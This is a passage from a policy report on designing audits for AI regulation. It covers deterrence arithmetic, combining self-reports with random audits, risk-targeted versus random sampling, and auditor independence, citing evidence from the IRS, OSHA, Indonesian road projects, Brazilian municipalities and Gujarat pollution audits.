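A regulator can avoid this trap if it commits to an audit rate and suppliers believe it. Suppose it promises to audit 12% of developers every year, whatever it finds. A violator now expects to lose 0.12 × 0.6 × $30 million, or $2.16 million, to gain $2 million. Every developer that does this calculation complies, so the violation rate falls from 10% to zero with only slightly more audits. Higher penalties also become useful again, because doubling the penalty lets the regulator cut the promised audit rate to 6% without encouraging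 violations.

Avenhaus reaches a similar result for arms inspectors whose tests sometimes produce false alarms about a compliant state. The state violates some of the time if the inspector has to decide case by case whether to inspect, but complies if the inspector can credibly announce how strict its tests will be. In that case, the inspector chooses the lowest rate of false alarms that still deters violations.

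A promise to audit at random is hard to keep, because once everyone complies the audits cost money and bring no benefit. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, adds that outsiders can hardly tell whether an auditor is following a random policy or putting any effort into its audits. An agency that promises to audit 12% of suppliers but audits only 5% can blame chance for a while. Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, finds that random inspection is part of the best scheme when the inspector can commit fully. With only limited commitment, the inspector's preferred outcome uses fixed rules about whom to inspect.

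Legislators who want random audits to keep suppliers honest should set the audit rate in law, fund the audits separately and hold the draw in public. EU market surveillance law does not set such a rate.

Commitment also has drawbacks. *Commitment versus Flexibility* considers violators who move first, doing something visible and hard to reverse that the enforcer must then respond to. For example, a developer might publish a model's weights without running the required tests. The regulator doesn't need random audits to find that violation, and it would regret having committed all its staff to them.

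### Reports plus random audits

Economic theory mostly favours combining self-reports with random checks. The problem is an old one in insurance, where a customer knows what it lost but the insurer must pay for an investigation to find out. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) showed that the cost of checking can make full insurance a bad deal and justify a deductible, which leaves small losses with the customer. According to Townsend's later *Information Constrained Insurance*, the 1979 paper also showed that random audits could leave both sides better off, but did not build them into its main argument.

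Mookherjee and Png's *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* models taxpayers who know their own income and a government that can observe it at a cost. The paper finds that, in very general circumstances, the government should audit some reports at random and reward the audited taxpayers who told the truth.

A hypothetical insurer shows why combining claims with audits is cheap. Customers report their own losses, so the insurer doesn't have to investigate every customer to learn who lost anything. It receives 1,000 claims, and checking them all reliably would cost $500,000, or $500 each. If a false claim is worth $5,000 and the penalty is $50,000, auditing one claim in ten costs $50,000 and is enough to deter false claims, which anyone could make freely if there were no audits.

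The reward for honesty is less intuitive. If each compliant supplier receives R after an audit that finds nothing wrong, a violator that the auditor catches loses R as well as paying F. The deterrence condition becomes:

a·s·(F + R) ≥ g

A reward for passing an audit works like a higher penalty, which is useful when the law caps fines for small firms. But the regulator has to pay every honest supplier it audits, and some violators it fails to catch. A refund of registration fees might be the most a legislature would accept.

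In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) find two advantages to having violators report themselves. The enforcer saves money because it need not search for those who come forward, and violators bear less risk because they exchange an uncertain penalty for a certain one. In the example with an 11% audit rate, a violator has about a one-in-15 chance of paying $30 million, an expected penalty of about $2 million. If the regulator lets any violator that confesses settle for just under $2 million, deterrence will hardly change.

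A regulator could let a supplier that finds a gap in its compliance admit it for a reduced penalty instead of signing a false declaration. This only works if the supplier thinks an audit might expose the gap anyway.

Lying also needs its own penalty. Polinsky's *Optimal Fines and Auditing When Wealth is Costly to Observe* looks at offenders who claim to be too poor to pay a fine. The best fine for a false claim equals the fine for the original offence divided by the audit probability, so if the enforcer checks one claim in ten, the fine for lying should be ten times the fine for the offence.

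Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for lying to an authority is lower than the one for the breach the lie conceals. Suppose a large company that admits a breach of its duties pays the maximum of 3% of turnover. If it lies when an authority asks, it pays 4% if the authority finds out (the same 3% plus 1% for lying) and nothing otherwise. Lying then costs less on average unless the chance of exposure is at least 75%. An authority that is already asking questions is more likely than usual to discover the truth, but a 75% chance is a lot to expect.

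### What happens when the threat of an audit rises

People respond to the threat of an audit. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010) describes a Danish experiment in which the tax authority audited a random group of taxpayers and later sent out letters warning of audits. Audited taxpayers reported substantially more income themselves afterwards. The letters also had a significant effect, which was larger when they stated a higher probability of an audit.

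Evasion was concentrated in income that only the taxpayer reported. For other income, a third party such as an employer or a bank also tells the tax office what it paid. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010) concludes that this reporting explains Denmark's low rate of evasion better than any moral reluctance to cheat. In the deterrence condition, a third-party report pushes a × s towards one with little effort, because a computer can compare the two figures on every return. AI regulators could try something similar with hiring tools. The supplier states the shortlisting rates for men and women, and employers hold the actual results, so requiring employers to submit those results would expose some false figures without an audit.

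The threat of an audit also works where corruption is common. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) ran an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with public money. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction began, officials in a randomly chosen group of villages learned that an audit was certain.

Olken measured the result independently of the government's auditors. Engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, while other staff surveyed local prices and asked workers about their wages. They also built four short test roads to find out how much material normally disappears without theft. The missing money was the difference between what the village said it had spent and what the road should have cost.

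In villages with the usual audit risk, 27.7% of the spending on the roads was missing, compared with 19.2% where an audit was certain. Olken puts the effect at about eight percentage points across his estimates, a cut of roughly 30%. One version of the analysis of the roads alone gives a fall of only 4.8 points, which could be due to chance. When culverts and other small works are included, every method gives a fall of about nine points.

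A smaller increase in audit risk had an effect in Brazil. In May 2009 the federal audit office told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, a year later. This raised their audit risk by about 20 percentage points. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) summarizes the trial and reports that the share of local purchasing processes involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%. This effect cannot be compared closely with the one in Indonesia, which was measured in missing road money. But nothing suggests that Indonesia's increase in audit risk, which was nearly five times as large, had five times the effect.

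### Why certain audits left so much money missing

Almost a fifth of the money was still missing in Indonesian villages that knew an audit was coming. The deterrence condition may explain this, because s and F were low even though the chance of an audit, a, was 100%.

The government's auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of the villages, but most of the problems were procedural. Half the villages had not kept the daily expenditure ledger properly, 38% had not followed purchasing procedures and 17% lacked some receipts. A missing receipt for 300 sacks of cement is suspicious but does not prove that anyone stole the cement. Auditors of AI companies could face the same problem, since a gap in a company's test log does not show that the company hid a bad result.

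Punishment was also weak. Village officials were rarely prosecuted, and the main threat was that the auditors would read their findings aloud at a public meeting. Olken estimates that guaranteed audits would reduce missing spending to about 6% where the village head faced re-election within two years and so had more to lose.

Brazil's experience also suggests that penalties matter. Since 2003 the federal audit office has chosen municipalities by public lottery and sent 10 to 15 auditors to each for a week or two. By February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. Some were chosen more than once, so Avis and colleagues could compare municipalities facing their first audit with those audited before. Corruption was about 8% lower in those audited before, and a past audit raised the likelihood of later legal action by 20%.

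Mayors' fear of legal costs accounts for an estimated 72% of the reduction, though this share comes from a model of mayors' behavior, not a direct measurement. The model predicts that raising legal costs by 10% would cut corruption by about 10%, and that raising the audit probability by 10% would cut it by about 15% among first-term mayors and 9% among second-term mayors. These similar effects fit the deterrence condition, in which a and F are multiplied together.

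### How far the effect spreads and how long it lasts

Most suppliers in an audit lottery are not audited, so the lottery's effect depends partly on what they hear about others. In Brazilian municipalities with local media, where mayors could learn the results of audits elsewhere, corruption fell by 7.5% for each additional neighbouring municipality that was audited. An AI regulator that keeps its findings confidential would lose much of this effect.

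Deterrence can also fade. Avis and colleagues describe a study of Puerto Rico by Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, in which audit reports published just before an election reduced municipal corruption in the short term, but the improvement disappeared in later rounds of audits. The effect may have lasted longer in Brazil partly because a lottery decided the audits, so politicians could not anticipate them.

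The evidence from American workplace inspections is mixed. From 1996 to 2006, California's safety agency randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but did not. Injuries fell by 9.4% more in the inspected group (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The study found no evidence of harm to jobs, sales or the survival of firms. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) said there was evidence that the lower injury rates lasted for at least five years, the longest period the study covered.

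The same researchers later examined a much larger federal programme, which used a lottery to choose which workplaces with high injury rates to inspect. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that supported the research, summarises it in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. The study covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years, which just missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The true effect of an inspection may be somewhat larger, since about a fifth of the chosen workplaces were never inspected and about a quarter of the others were inspected within the next three years. Each inspection cost the agency about $3,400 and prevented an estimated 0.8 injuries.

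Several older studies found no link between inspections and injuries. They did not use random selection, so they are weaker evidence, but together with the federal trial they suggest that California's 9.4% is towards the upper end of what to expect. These studies also don't measure the full effect of deterrence, because they compare inspected workplaces with uninspected ones and so miss any effect that the threat of inspection had on both.

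### Side effects of auditing

Some violators switch to misconduct that auditors do not check. Indonesian auditors looked at accounts and construction but not at who was hired, and in villages that were certain to be audited, project officials' relatives were more likely to get work on the road. Olken treats this as suggestive evidence that officials replaced one kind of corruption with another, but notes that relatives might have been more reliable workers. If AI auditors check hiring tools only for sex and race bias, suppliers may give less attention to bias against disabled people.

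Audits can also weaken other kinds of oversight. Olken also tested community monitoring by distributing hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the average effect on missing money was small and not statistically significant. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the data and found that community monitoring did reduce missing money substantially in villages without an audit. The effect vanished in audited villages, perhaps because villagers left the job to the auditors. An AI regulator that relies on complaints and whistleblowers should watch for a similar effect when it starts an audit programme.

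Better enforcement can make the official record look worse. In the late 1980s, American safety officials imposed multi-million-dollar fines on a few large plants for keeping poor injury records, and the injury rates that very large plants reported more than doubled. The California study used workers' compensation claims to avoid this problem. If AI incident reports rise after a round of audits, the increase may be a sign that the audits are working.

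### Applying the condition to AI companies

For frontier developers, the main difficulty is that penalties are small compared with the money at stake. Suppose a company has a turnover of €1 billion, a new model will bring in a fifth of it, and proper testing would delay the release by a month. The delay would cost up to €17 million in sales. The maximum fine under the AI Act is 3% of turnover, or €30 million. If an audit detects 60% of violations, the regulator would need a 93% chance of auditing the company to offset the gain from skipping the tests. The required probability is the same for a larger company, because the fine and the gain both rise in proportion to turnover.

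This calculation overstates the gain, because revenue is not profit and some customers would wait a month. It also assumes the maximum fine, which a regulator may not impose. Even so, it suggests that an audit must be almost certain to deter frontier developers, which is feasible because there are few of them. With a $1 million penalty, no audit rate would be high enough to deter them.

Courts can also take away the profits from a violation, as California's attorney general is asking in the suit against OpenAI. On its own, this deters only if detection is certain, because a company with any chance of escaping detection can still expect to profit if getting caught means losing only what it gained.

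Some harms are also larger than any company could pay for. If the state has a 50% chance of tracing a $10 billion harm to the developer that caused it, the penalty would have to be $20 billion to make the developer take full account of the harm. A company worth $3 billion cannot lose more than that, so the remaining $17 billion has no effect on its decisions. This is a good argument for auditing precautions instead of relying on liability after a disaster. A large developer can pay a $30 million penalty for skipping $2 million of tests, and would want to avoid it.

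Ambiguous rules weaken deterrence in a different way. If a standard is unclear, auditors will miss some violators and wrongly accuse some compliant suppliers. Let w be the chance that an audit wrongly condemns a compliant supplier. Complying no longer guarantees safety, so the condition becomes:

a·(s − w)·F ≥ g

When an audit catches a non-compliant supplier 60% of the time (s) and the penalty is $30 million, an 11% chance of an audit is enough to deter a supplier from skipping $2 million of tests. That figure rises to 17% if audits also wrongly condemn compliant suppliers 20% of the time (w). If auditors condemn compliant and non-compliant suppliers equally often, no penalty deters anyone. OpenAI and its critics read the same safeguard rule differently in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which suggests that wrongful findings are a real problem for frameworks that companies write themselves.

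Finally, no penalty can deter a violation that the supplier doesn't know about. If the hiring-tool maker has no idea that its product marks down applicants with career breaks, it can't weigh the gain against a fine. A penalty might still persuade the company to test more thoroughly, but only if it applies even when the company didn't know about the violation. If the law punishes only knowing violations, a company may find it safer not to test.

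The field evidence fits this distinction. In Brazil, past audits reduced corruption but had no detectable effect on mismanagement. Inspections may do better because inspectors can tell people about problems they had overlooked, and Levine lists information from inspectors among the possible reasons for improved compliance in California. This information directly helps only the workplaces that inspectors visit. A regulator that audits one hiring tool in 25 each year would need to publish the faults it finds so that the makers of the other 24 can look for them.

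## Should the sample be random or aimed at the riskiest systems?

A regulator with a useful risk score should aim most of its audits at the riskiest systems and choose the rest at random. The targeted audits find more violators, while the random ones show how common violations are and whether the score predicts them.

### One hundred audits in a market of 2,000

Suppose 200 of 2,000 registered AI systems break the rules, and the regulator can afford 100 audits, which never miss a violation. The 200 systems with the highest risk scores include 80 of the violators. If the regulator audits 100 randomly chosen systems from those 200, it can expect to find 40 violators. If it draws 100 at random from the whole register, it can expect to find 10.

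But the regulator learns nothing from the targeted audits about the other 1,800 systems, which include 120 violators. The audit results would be the same if those systems included no violators, or 1,000.

One compromise is to aim 70 audits at the high scorers and draw 30 systems at random from the whole register. The targeted audits find about 28 violators and the random ones about three, for a total of about 31. Each audit the regulator switches from targeted to random finds 0.3 fewer violators on average, because the hit rate falls from 40% to 10%.

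| Targeted audits | Random audits | Violators found | 95% interval for violators in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 40 | No estimate |
| 70 | 30 | 31 | 40 to 530 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 | 70 to 440 |
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 100 to 350 |

These intervals are based on the random audits alone, assuming those audits find the expected number of violators. The regulator can get a slightly better estimate from the same 100 audits if it randomly draws 70 of the 200 high scorers and 30 of the other 1,800 systems. Each audited high scorer then represents about 2.9 systems, and each of the others represents 60. If the audits find 28 violators among the high scorers and two among the others, the estimate is 80 + 120 = 200 violators, with an interval of roughly 90 to 480. The regulator finds about one fewer violator this way. The estimate is still rough, since one more violator among the 30 would raise it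 by 60.

### What targeting gains

Extra inspections can achieve little without targeting, as an experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat shows. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspection rate for one group of industrial plants but required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random. Compliance rose only slightly, and the random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the ones officials chose themselves.

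When officials could choose which plants to inspect, they concentrated on those they expected to be dirtiest. Those plants might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by officials cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure comes from simulations with a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that the extra random inspections did little. They also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, which suggests that even a rough idea of which plants pollute most can make inspections much more effective.

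The American evidence comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which ran the federal inspection lottery that Arnold Ventures summarised. OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024). Under the lottery programme, OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries each year and listed the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates. If a local office could not inspect every listed workplace in its area, software selected some at random.

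Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used this lottery to estimate how much inspections helped at different kinds of workplace, and whether inspecting a different list of workplaces would have prevented more injuries. On average, each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. Arnold Ventures' lower figure of 0.8 covers four years and is not adjusted for later inspections in the comparison group.

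OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections if it had sent inspectors where a machine-learning model predicted they would reduce injuries most. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many. The benefits were similar when the models were trained only on the 2001–2006 lists and then used to choose workplaces from the 2007–2010 lists, so hindsight doesn't explain the gain.

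The workplaces with the worst records are not necessarily the ones that inspections help most. Similarly, a hiring tool used by two small firms may be the most likely in the market to break the rules, but an AI regulator could prevent more harm by correcting a milder fault in a tool that scores two million applicants.

Targeting can also become an excuse for cutting audits. Leaders of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, say it will do fewer audits but target them better, according to Kiplinger's *Fewer IRS Audits Doesn't Mean It's a Tax Cheat Free-For-All*. Audits of people with incomes of $10 million or more fell from 6,786 in fiscal year 2025 to 2,264 in fiscal year 2026. To catch as many evaders with a third of the audits, the IRS would have to triple the share of audits that find evasion, which is impossible if that share was already more than a third.

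### What random audits add

The IRS has long used both random and targeted audits. Its National Research Program examines a random sample of tax returns almost line by line. The vast majority of IRS audits are operational audits, which target particular problems on returns that seem suspicious.

The IRS uses the research audits to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay on time. It also uses them to train a risk score called DIF, which helps select returns for operational audits. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the IRS uses no data from operational audits to train DIF or to estimate how much income individuals misreport.

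Research audits can also help show what auditors miss. The IRS compares the results of different examiners who have audited similar returns, and it estimates that they miss nearly half of what individuals underreport. Adjusting for this raised the estimate of individual underreporting for tax years 2014 to 2016 from $145 billion to $278 billion, according to GAO's *Tax Gap*. Outside experts have questioned the method, and IRS officials don't know whether its estimates are too high or too low. They say they can't test it in the field because they can't audit the same taxpayer twice. An AI regulator could avoid this problem if the law let it send a second auditor to the same supplier to back-check the first audit.

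The IRS has cut the programme despite these benefits. It reduced the research sample from about 45,000 returns for tax year 2001 to about 14,000 for 2015 and 4,000 for 2021, which it attributes to declining resources. As a result, the sample now includes fewer than 500 returns a year that claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low-paid workers, down from more than 2,500. The IRS has also started to target part of the sample by risk. For 2021, it drew 1,500 returns from across the population and the other 2,500 from those likely to owe much more tax.

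Henderson and colleagues tested whether a single selection method could both find unpaid tax and estimate how much there was. They simulated a tax system using the results of research audits for 2006 to 2014, so the right answers were already known. Each year, a program chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns and learned the results only a year later, as a real agency might.

Their own method is a weighted lottery. The program sorts returns into bands by predicted underpayment, picks a band at random with higher bands more likely to be chosen, and then picks a return at random from that band. Because each return's chance of selection is known, the program can give more weight to returns that were unlikely to be selected, as the AI regulator does when it counts some audited systems as 60 each.

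| Selection method | Unpaid tax found over nine years | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the estimates | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Always the highest predictions | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
| Weighted lottery | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 38% |
| Weighted lottery with steadier estimates | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38% |

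The weighted lottery found about 5% less tax than pure targeting, and its estimates were right on average. But they varied about twice as much as those from a purely random sample, so an estimate for a single year could easily be a third too high or too low. An AI regulator with 100 audits would get even less precise estimates, and would have to combine several years of results before it could say much about trends.

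### Scores that learn from their own choices

A risk score can mislead the regulator if it is based only on the cases the regulator chose to audit. Suppose 10% of hiring tools and 10% of education tools break the rules, but the regulator believes that hiring tools are riskier. It audits 80 hiring tools and 20 education tools, and finds eight violators in hiring and two in education. If the score just counts the violations found in past audits, hiring looks four times as risky, so it gets even more audits the next year.

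A score that uses violation rates avoids this mistake, since both rates are 10%. But if the regulator stops auditing education tools, it will have no new rate for them, and a fault that later spreads among them will never enter the data. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the regulator learns the outcome only for the systems it audits.

The IRS simulation suggests that such feedback does not always ruin detection. The program that always chose the highest predictions found the most tax, perhaps because its prediction errors and the changing mix of returns led it to audit a fair variety of them. Henderson and colleagues warn that this may not happen in a larger population. The feedback harmed the estimates more than it harmed detection, but making just a tenth of the audits random reduced the estimates' average error from 16.4% to 6.1%.

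Random audits also helped to explain a racial disparity in the IRS's targeted audits. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it did not consider race when selecting returns.

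Part of the reason is that the IRS audits people who claim the EITC more often than most taxpayers. But even among EITC claimants, Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as others. Ordinary audit records could not explain why, because they cover only the returns the IRS chose to audit. The researchers therefore used nearly 72,000 random audits to simulate other ways of choosing which returns to audit.

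The cause was largely the IRS's choice of target. The simulated selection chose Black claimants more often than others when it targeted overclaimed credits, as the IRS's main EITC programme does, but less often when it targeted the largest total of unpaid tax. The claimants who underreported most tended to have hidden business income and were disproportionately not Black. Targeting total unpaid tax would have found more of it, but each audit would have cost more.

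The IRS has since acknowledged the disparity, tested two new selection models and reduced its EITC audits, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024*. The IRS had no results yet when that review appeared.

An AI regulator could make a similar mistake. Missing documents are quick to find and easy to count, so early audits will turn up many of them. A score trained to predict "any violation" would then send auditors to small suppliers with untidy files, and they might overlook a large supplier with an immaculate file and a discriminatory tool. The regulator needs to decide which violations matter most before it trains a score to predict them.

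Some newer IRS models look for unusual patterns in current returns instead of learning from past audits. That would suit a new AI regulator, which has no past audits. But a return can be unusual without being wrong, and only audits can show whether the model selects the right returns. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury's tax inspector general (TIGTA), found that the IRS had no process for checking whether its models outperformed the older methods. In a pilot, one model brought in more money per hour of audit work but also selected more taxpayers who owed nothing extra.

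### Predictable scores and random inspectors

A small random draw does little to deter suppliers that know their score is low. In the example with 2,000 systems, drawing 30 at random gives them a 1.5% chance of an audit, so deterring them would take a penalty about 67 times the gain from breaking the rule. At this scale, random audits are more useful for measuring violations than for preventing them.

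Regulators therefore try to keep their scores hard to predict. The IRS keeps the details of its selection rules confidential. OSHA's cut-offs usually changed each year and applied to injury rates from two years earlier, so a workplace could hardly know how many injuries it could report without being put on the list. Johnson and colleagues found no sign that workplaces manipulated their reports to stay just below the cut-offs.

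Secrecy can also weaken deterrence. OSHA was about 31 percentage points more likely to inspect a workplace that year or the next if it was just above a cut-off for the inspection list rather than just below it. Yet among workplaces that OSHA didn't inspect, those above the cut-off had no fewer injuries the following year. OSHA did not tell workplaces they were on the list until an inspector arrived, so they may not have known that an inspection had become more likely. An AI regulator could announce how many audits it will do in each sector, and how many will be random, while keeping the scoring formula secret.

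China has gone further in limiting officials' discretion. In 2015 its central government told regulators to draw both the firm and the inspector by lot and to publish the results, a policy known as "double random, one public". This makes it harder for officials to harass some businesses and protect others, and for a firm to win over its inspector in advance.

The Gujarat experiment suggests that choosing firms purely at random could make inspections less effective, because it ignores what officials know about likely violators. China's later rules reduce this problem by letting regulators inspect riskier firms more often and making exceptions for especially hazardous fields.

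A regulator can choose which systems to audit by risk and still assign the auditors at random. Random assignment also helps measure audit sensitivity. Suppose two auditors each examine 100 randomly assigned systems, and one reports 24 violators while the other reports 8. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap, so either the second auditor is missing violations or the first is reporting some that don't exist. Back-checks on a few of their cases would show which.

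### What a score for AI systems could use

The purposes that suppliers enter in the EU database are enough to give each system a crude risk score based on its sector. The number of people a system affects is a better guide to possible harm, but it is little help in predicting whether the supplier breaks the rules. The regulator would probably have to ask suppliers or their customers for that number.

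Using incident reports to choose which AI systems to audit can penalise companies that report honestly. The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) describes how targeting by reported injury rates led OSHA to many fully compliant firms and away from dangerous ones that reported inaccurately or had not yet had a serious accident. OSHA partly addressed this by checking the injury logs of a random sample of workplaces, with large fines for inaccurate reports. It also put some workplaces on its inspection list because they had not answered the injury survey or had reported suspiciously few injuries. An AI regulator could likewise look more closely at widely used products with no reported incidents.

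Capability matters most for general-purpose models. For a hiring tool, it is more useful to know which model the tool runs on and whether auditors have found faults in other products that use the same model.

Past errors in a supplier's declarations may turn out to be the best predictor, but the regulator will have no record of them at first. It could start with the supplier's record under other laws, such as data protection. The researchers who criticised OSHA's targeting suspected that financial trouble and breaches of other rules would predict serious hazards better than injury rates, though they had not yet tested this. A regulator could also give extra points to products whose suppliers claim that a listed use is not high-risk.

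A regulator will have very little data at first for training a risk score. A hundred random audits would find about ten violators, spread over the AI Act's eight areas of high-risk use. Some areas would have one violator and others none, which is far too few to tell whether an area's true rate is 5% or 15%. The results may also arrive late. Audits that the IRS closed in fiscal year 2023 had taken more than a year on average for mid-sized corporations, so an AI regulator might have to choose its second batch before finishing the first.

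A sensible start would therefore be a simple points system written by experts, with audits divided equally between high scorers and a random draw. If the points system is as good as the score in the example, this split finds 25 violators a year, compared with 40 under pure targeting. If the points system is no better than chance, the split finds as many violators as a fully random sample would, because both halves find them at the same rate.

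After three years, the regulator would have done 150 random audits and found about 15 violators in them. If six of the 15 had scores in the top tenth of the market, the points system would be working as well as the score in the example, and the regulator could move more of its audits to the high scorers. If only one or two did, the points system would be little better than choosing systems at random.

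## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

It matters a great deal, because an auditor that depends on a company for future work has a reason to please it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors chosen and paid by factories falsely reported 29% of pollution readings as within the legal limit. A reform that changed who assigned, paid and rechecked the auditors cut false reports by about 80%. Under the first American laws on AI audits, the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

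### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced a yearly audit for plants with high pollution potential. The plant hires and pays an outside firm, which visits three times a year, measures air and water pollutants, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. On paper the scheme has strong safeguards. Audit teams need relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, a firm can audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and firms that file inaccurate reports can lose their certificates.

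The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator, alongside their experiment with extra inspections. It covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that needed an audit by a private firm. A random 240 stayed under the old system. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

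- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings, usually within two weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

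Near the end, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at some plants under the old system. For particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke, auditors there had reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, but the back-checks found 19% in that range. Auditors had reported 7% of plants over the limit, and the back-checks found 59%.

The auditors probably invented figures that would pass without attracting attention. If plants had really been emitting just under the limit to comply as cheaply as possible, the back-checks would have shown the same cluster. An AI regulator could look for similar clusters. If auditors of hiring tools often reported impact ratios of 0.81 and almost never 0.79, for example, the regulator would have good reason to recheck some of the tools.

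Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant, a fall of about 80%. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still reported 39% of plants as just under the particulate limit, while back-checks found 14% there.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time. These firms reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. The improvement therefore came from the firms' incentives, and vetting them for honesty would probably have achieved much less.

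Some plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution could be due to chance. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine, such as the plants' records of earlier violations.

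The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants. Those plants risked the most from honest reports, since the regulator saves its harshest penalties for extreme violators. In the year before the study, it had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants. Honest audits would probably have had less effect under a regulator that rarely punished anyone.

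### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't separate the effects of the individual parts, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package. There is weaker evidence on two of them, pay for accuracy and back-checks. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, and did not jump at the others. Auditors who had recently been back-checked at a plant under the old system also became more accurate at such plants, presumably because they realised that someone might check them there too.

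Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform support one another. If auditors receive a higher fee but nobody checks them, they can keep the fee and still take a bribe. If a regulator back-checks auditors but lets plants choose them, a reputation for leniency still brings in business. Random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. A law that copies only one part of the reform therefore cannot count on an 80% fall in false reports.

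Pollution is also easier to back-check than much of what an AI auditor examines. A second technician can measure the same chimney's emissions ten days later, but honest auditors may disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. Back-checks would work best on claims that a second team can reproduce, such as a test score, or confirm from records, such as whether the company ran a test before release.

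### Aircraft, accounts and online platforms

The US Federal Aviation Administration lets Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing aircraft on its behalf. An employee who certifies the employer's product is even less independent than a hired auditor. Critics of this arrangement often cite the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software. But the pilots deceived the agency's own staff, so having a regulator choose the examiner would not by itself have prevented the deception.

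Listed companies choose and pay their financial auditors. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a board that decides which firms may audit US public companies, inspects their work and can fine them. Its inspectors re-examine selected audits and regularly find some where the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion, even though these firms are licensed and have reputations to protect. The deficiency rate overstates how common the problem is, because inspectors pick many audits for their higher risk, and a deficient audit does not mean that the accounts were wrong.

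Credit ratings allow a more direct comparison. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who studied companies rated by two agencies, one that charges the companies it rates and one that charges investors. The ratings differed more where the agency that charges companies probably had more business at stake.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for a yearly independent audit. It bans audit fees that depend on the result and makes a platform change auditors after ten years at most. The European Commission receives the reports and can investigate the platforms itself, so it can test an auditor's conclusions, but the law does not require regular back-checks. The law firm Cooley sees the same shift towards outside verification in Illinois's new AI law.

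### What American AI audit laws provide

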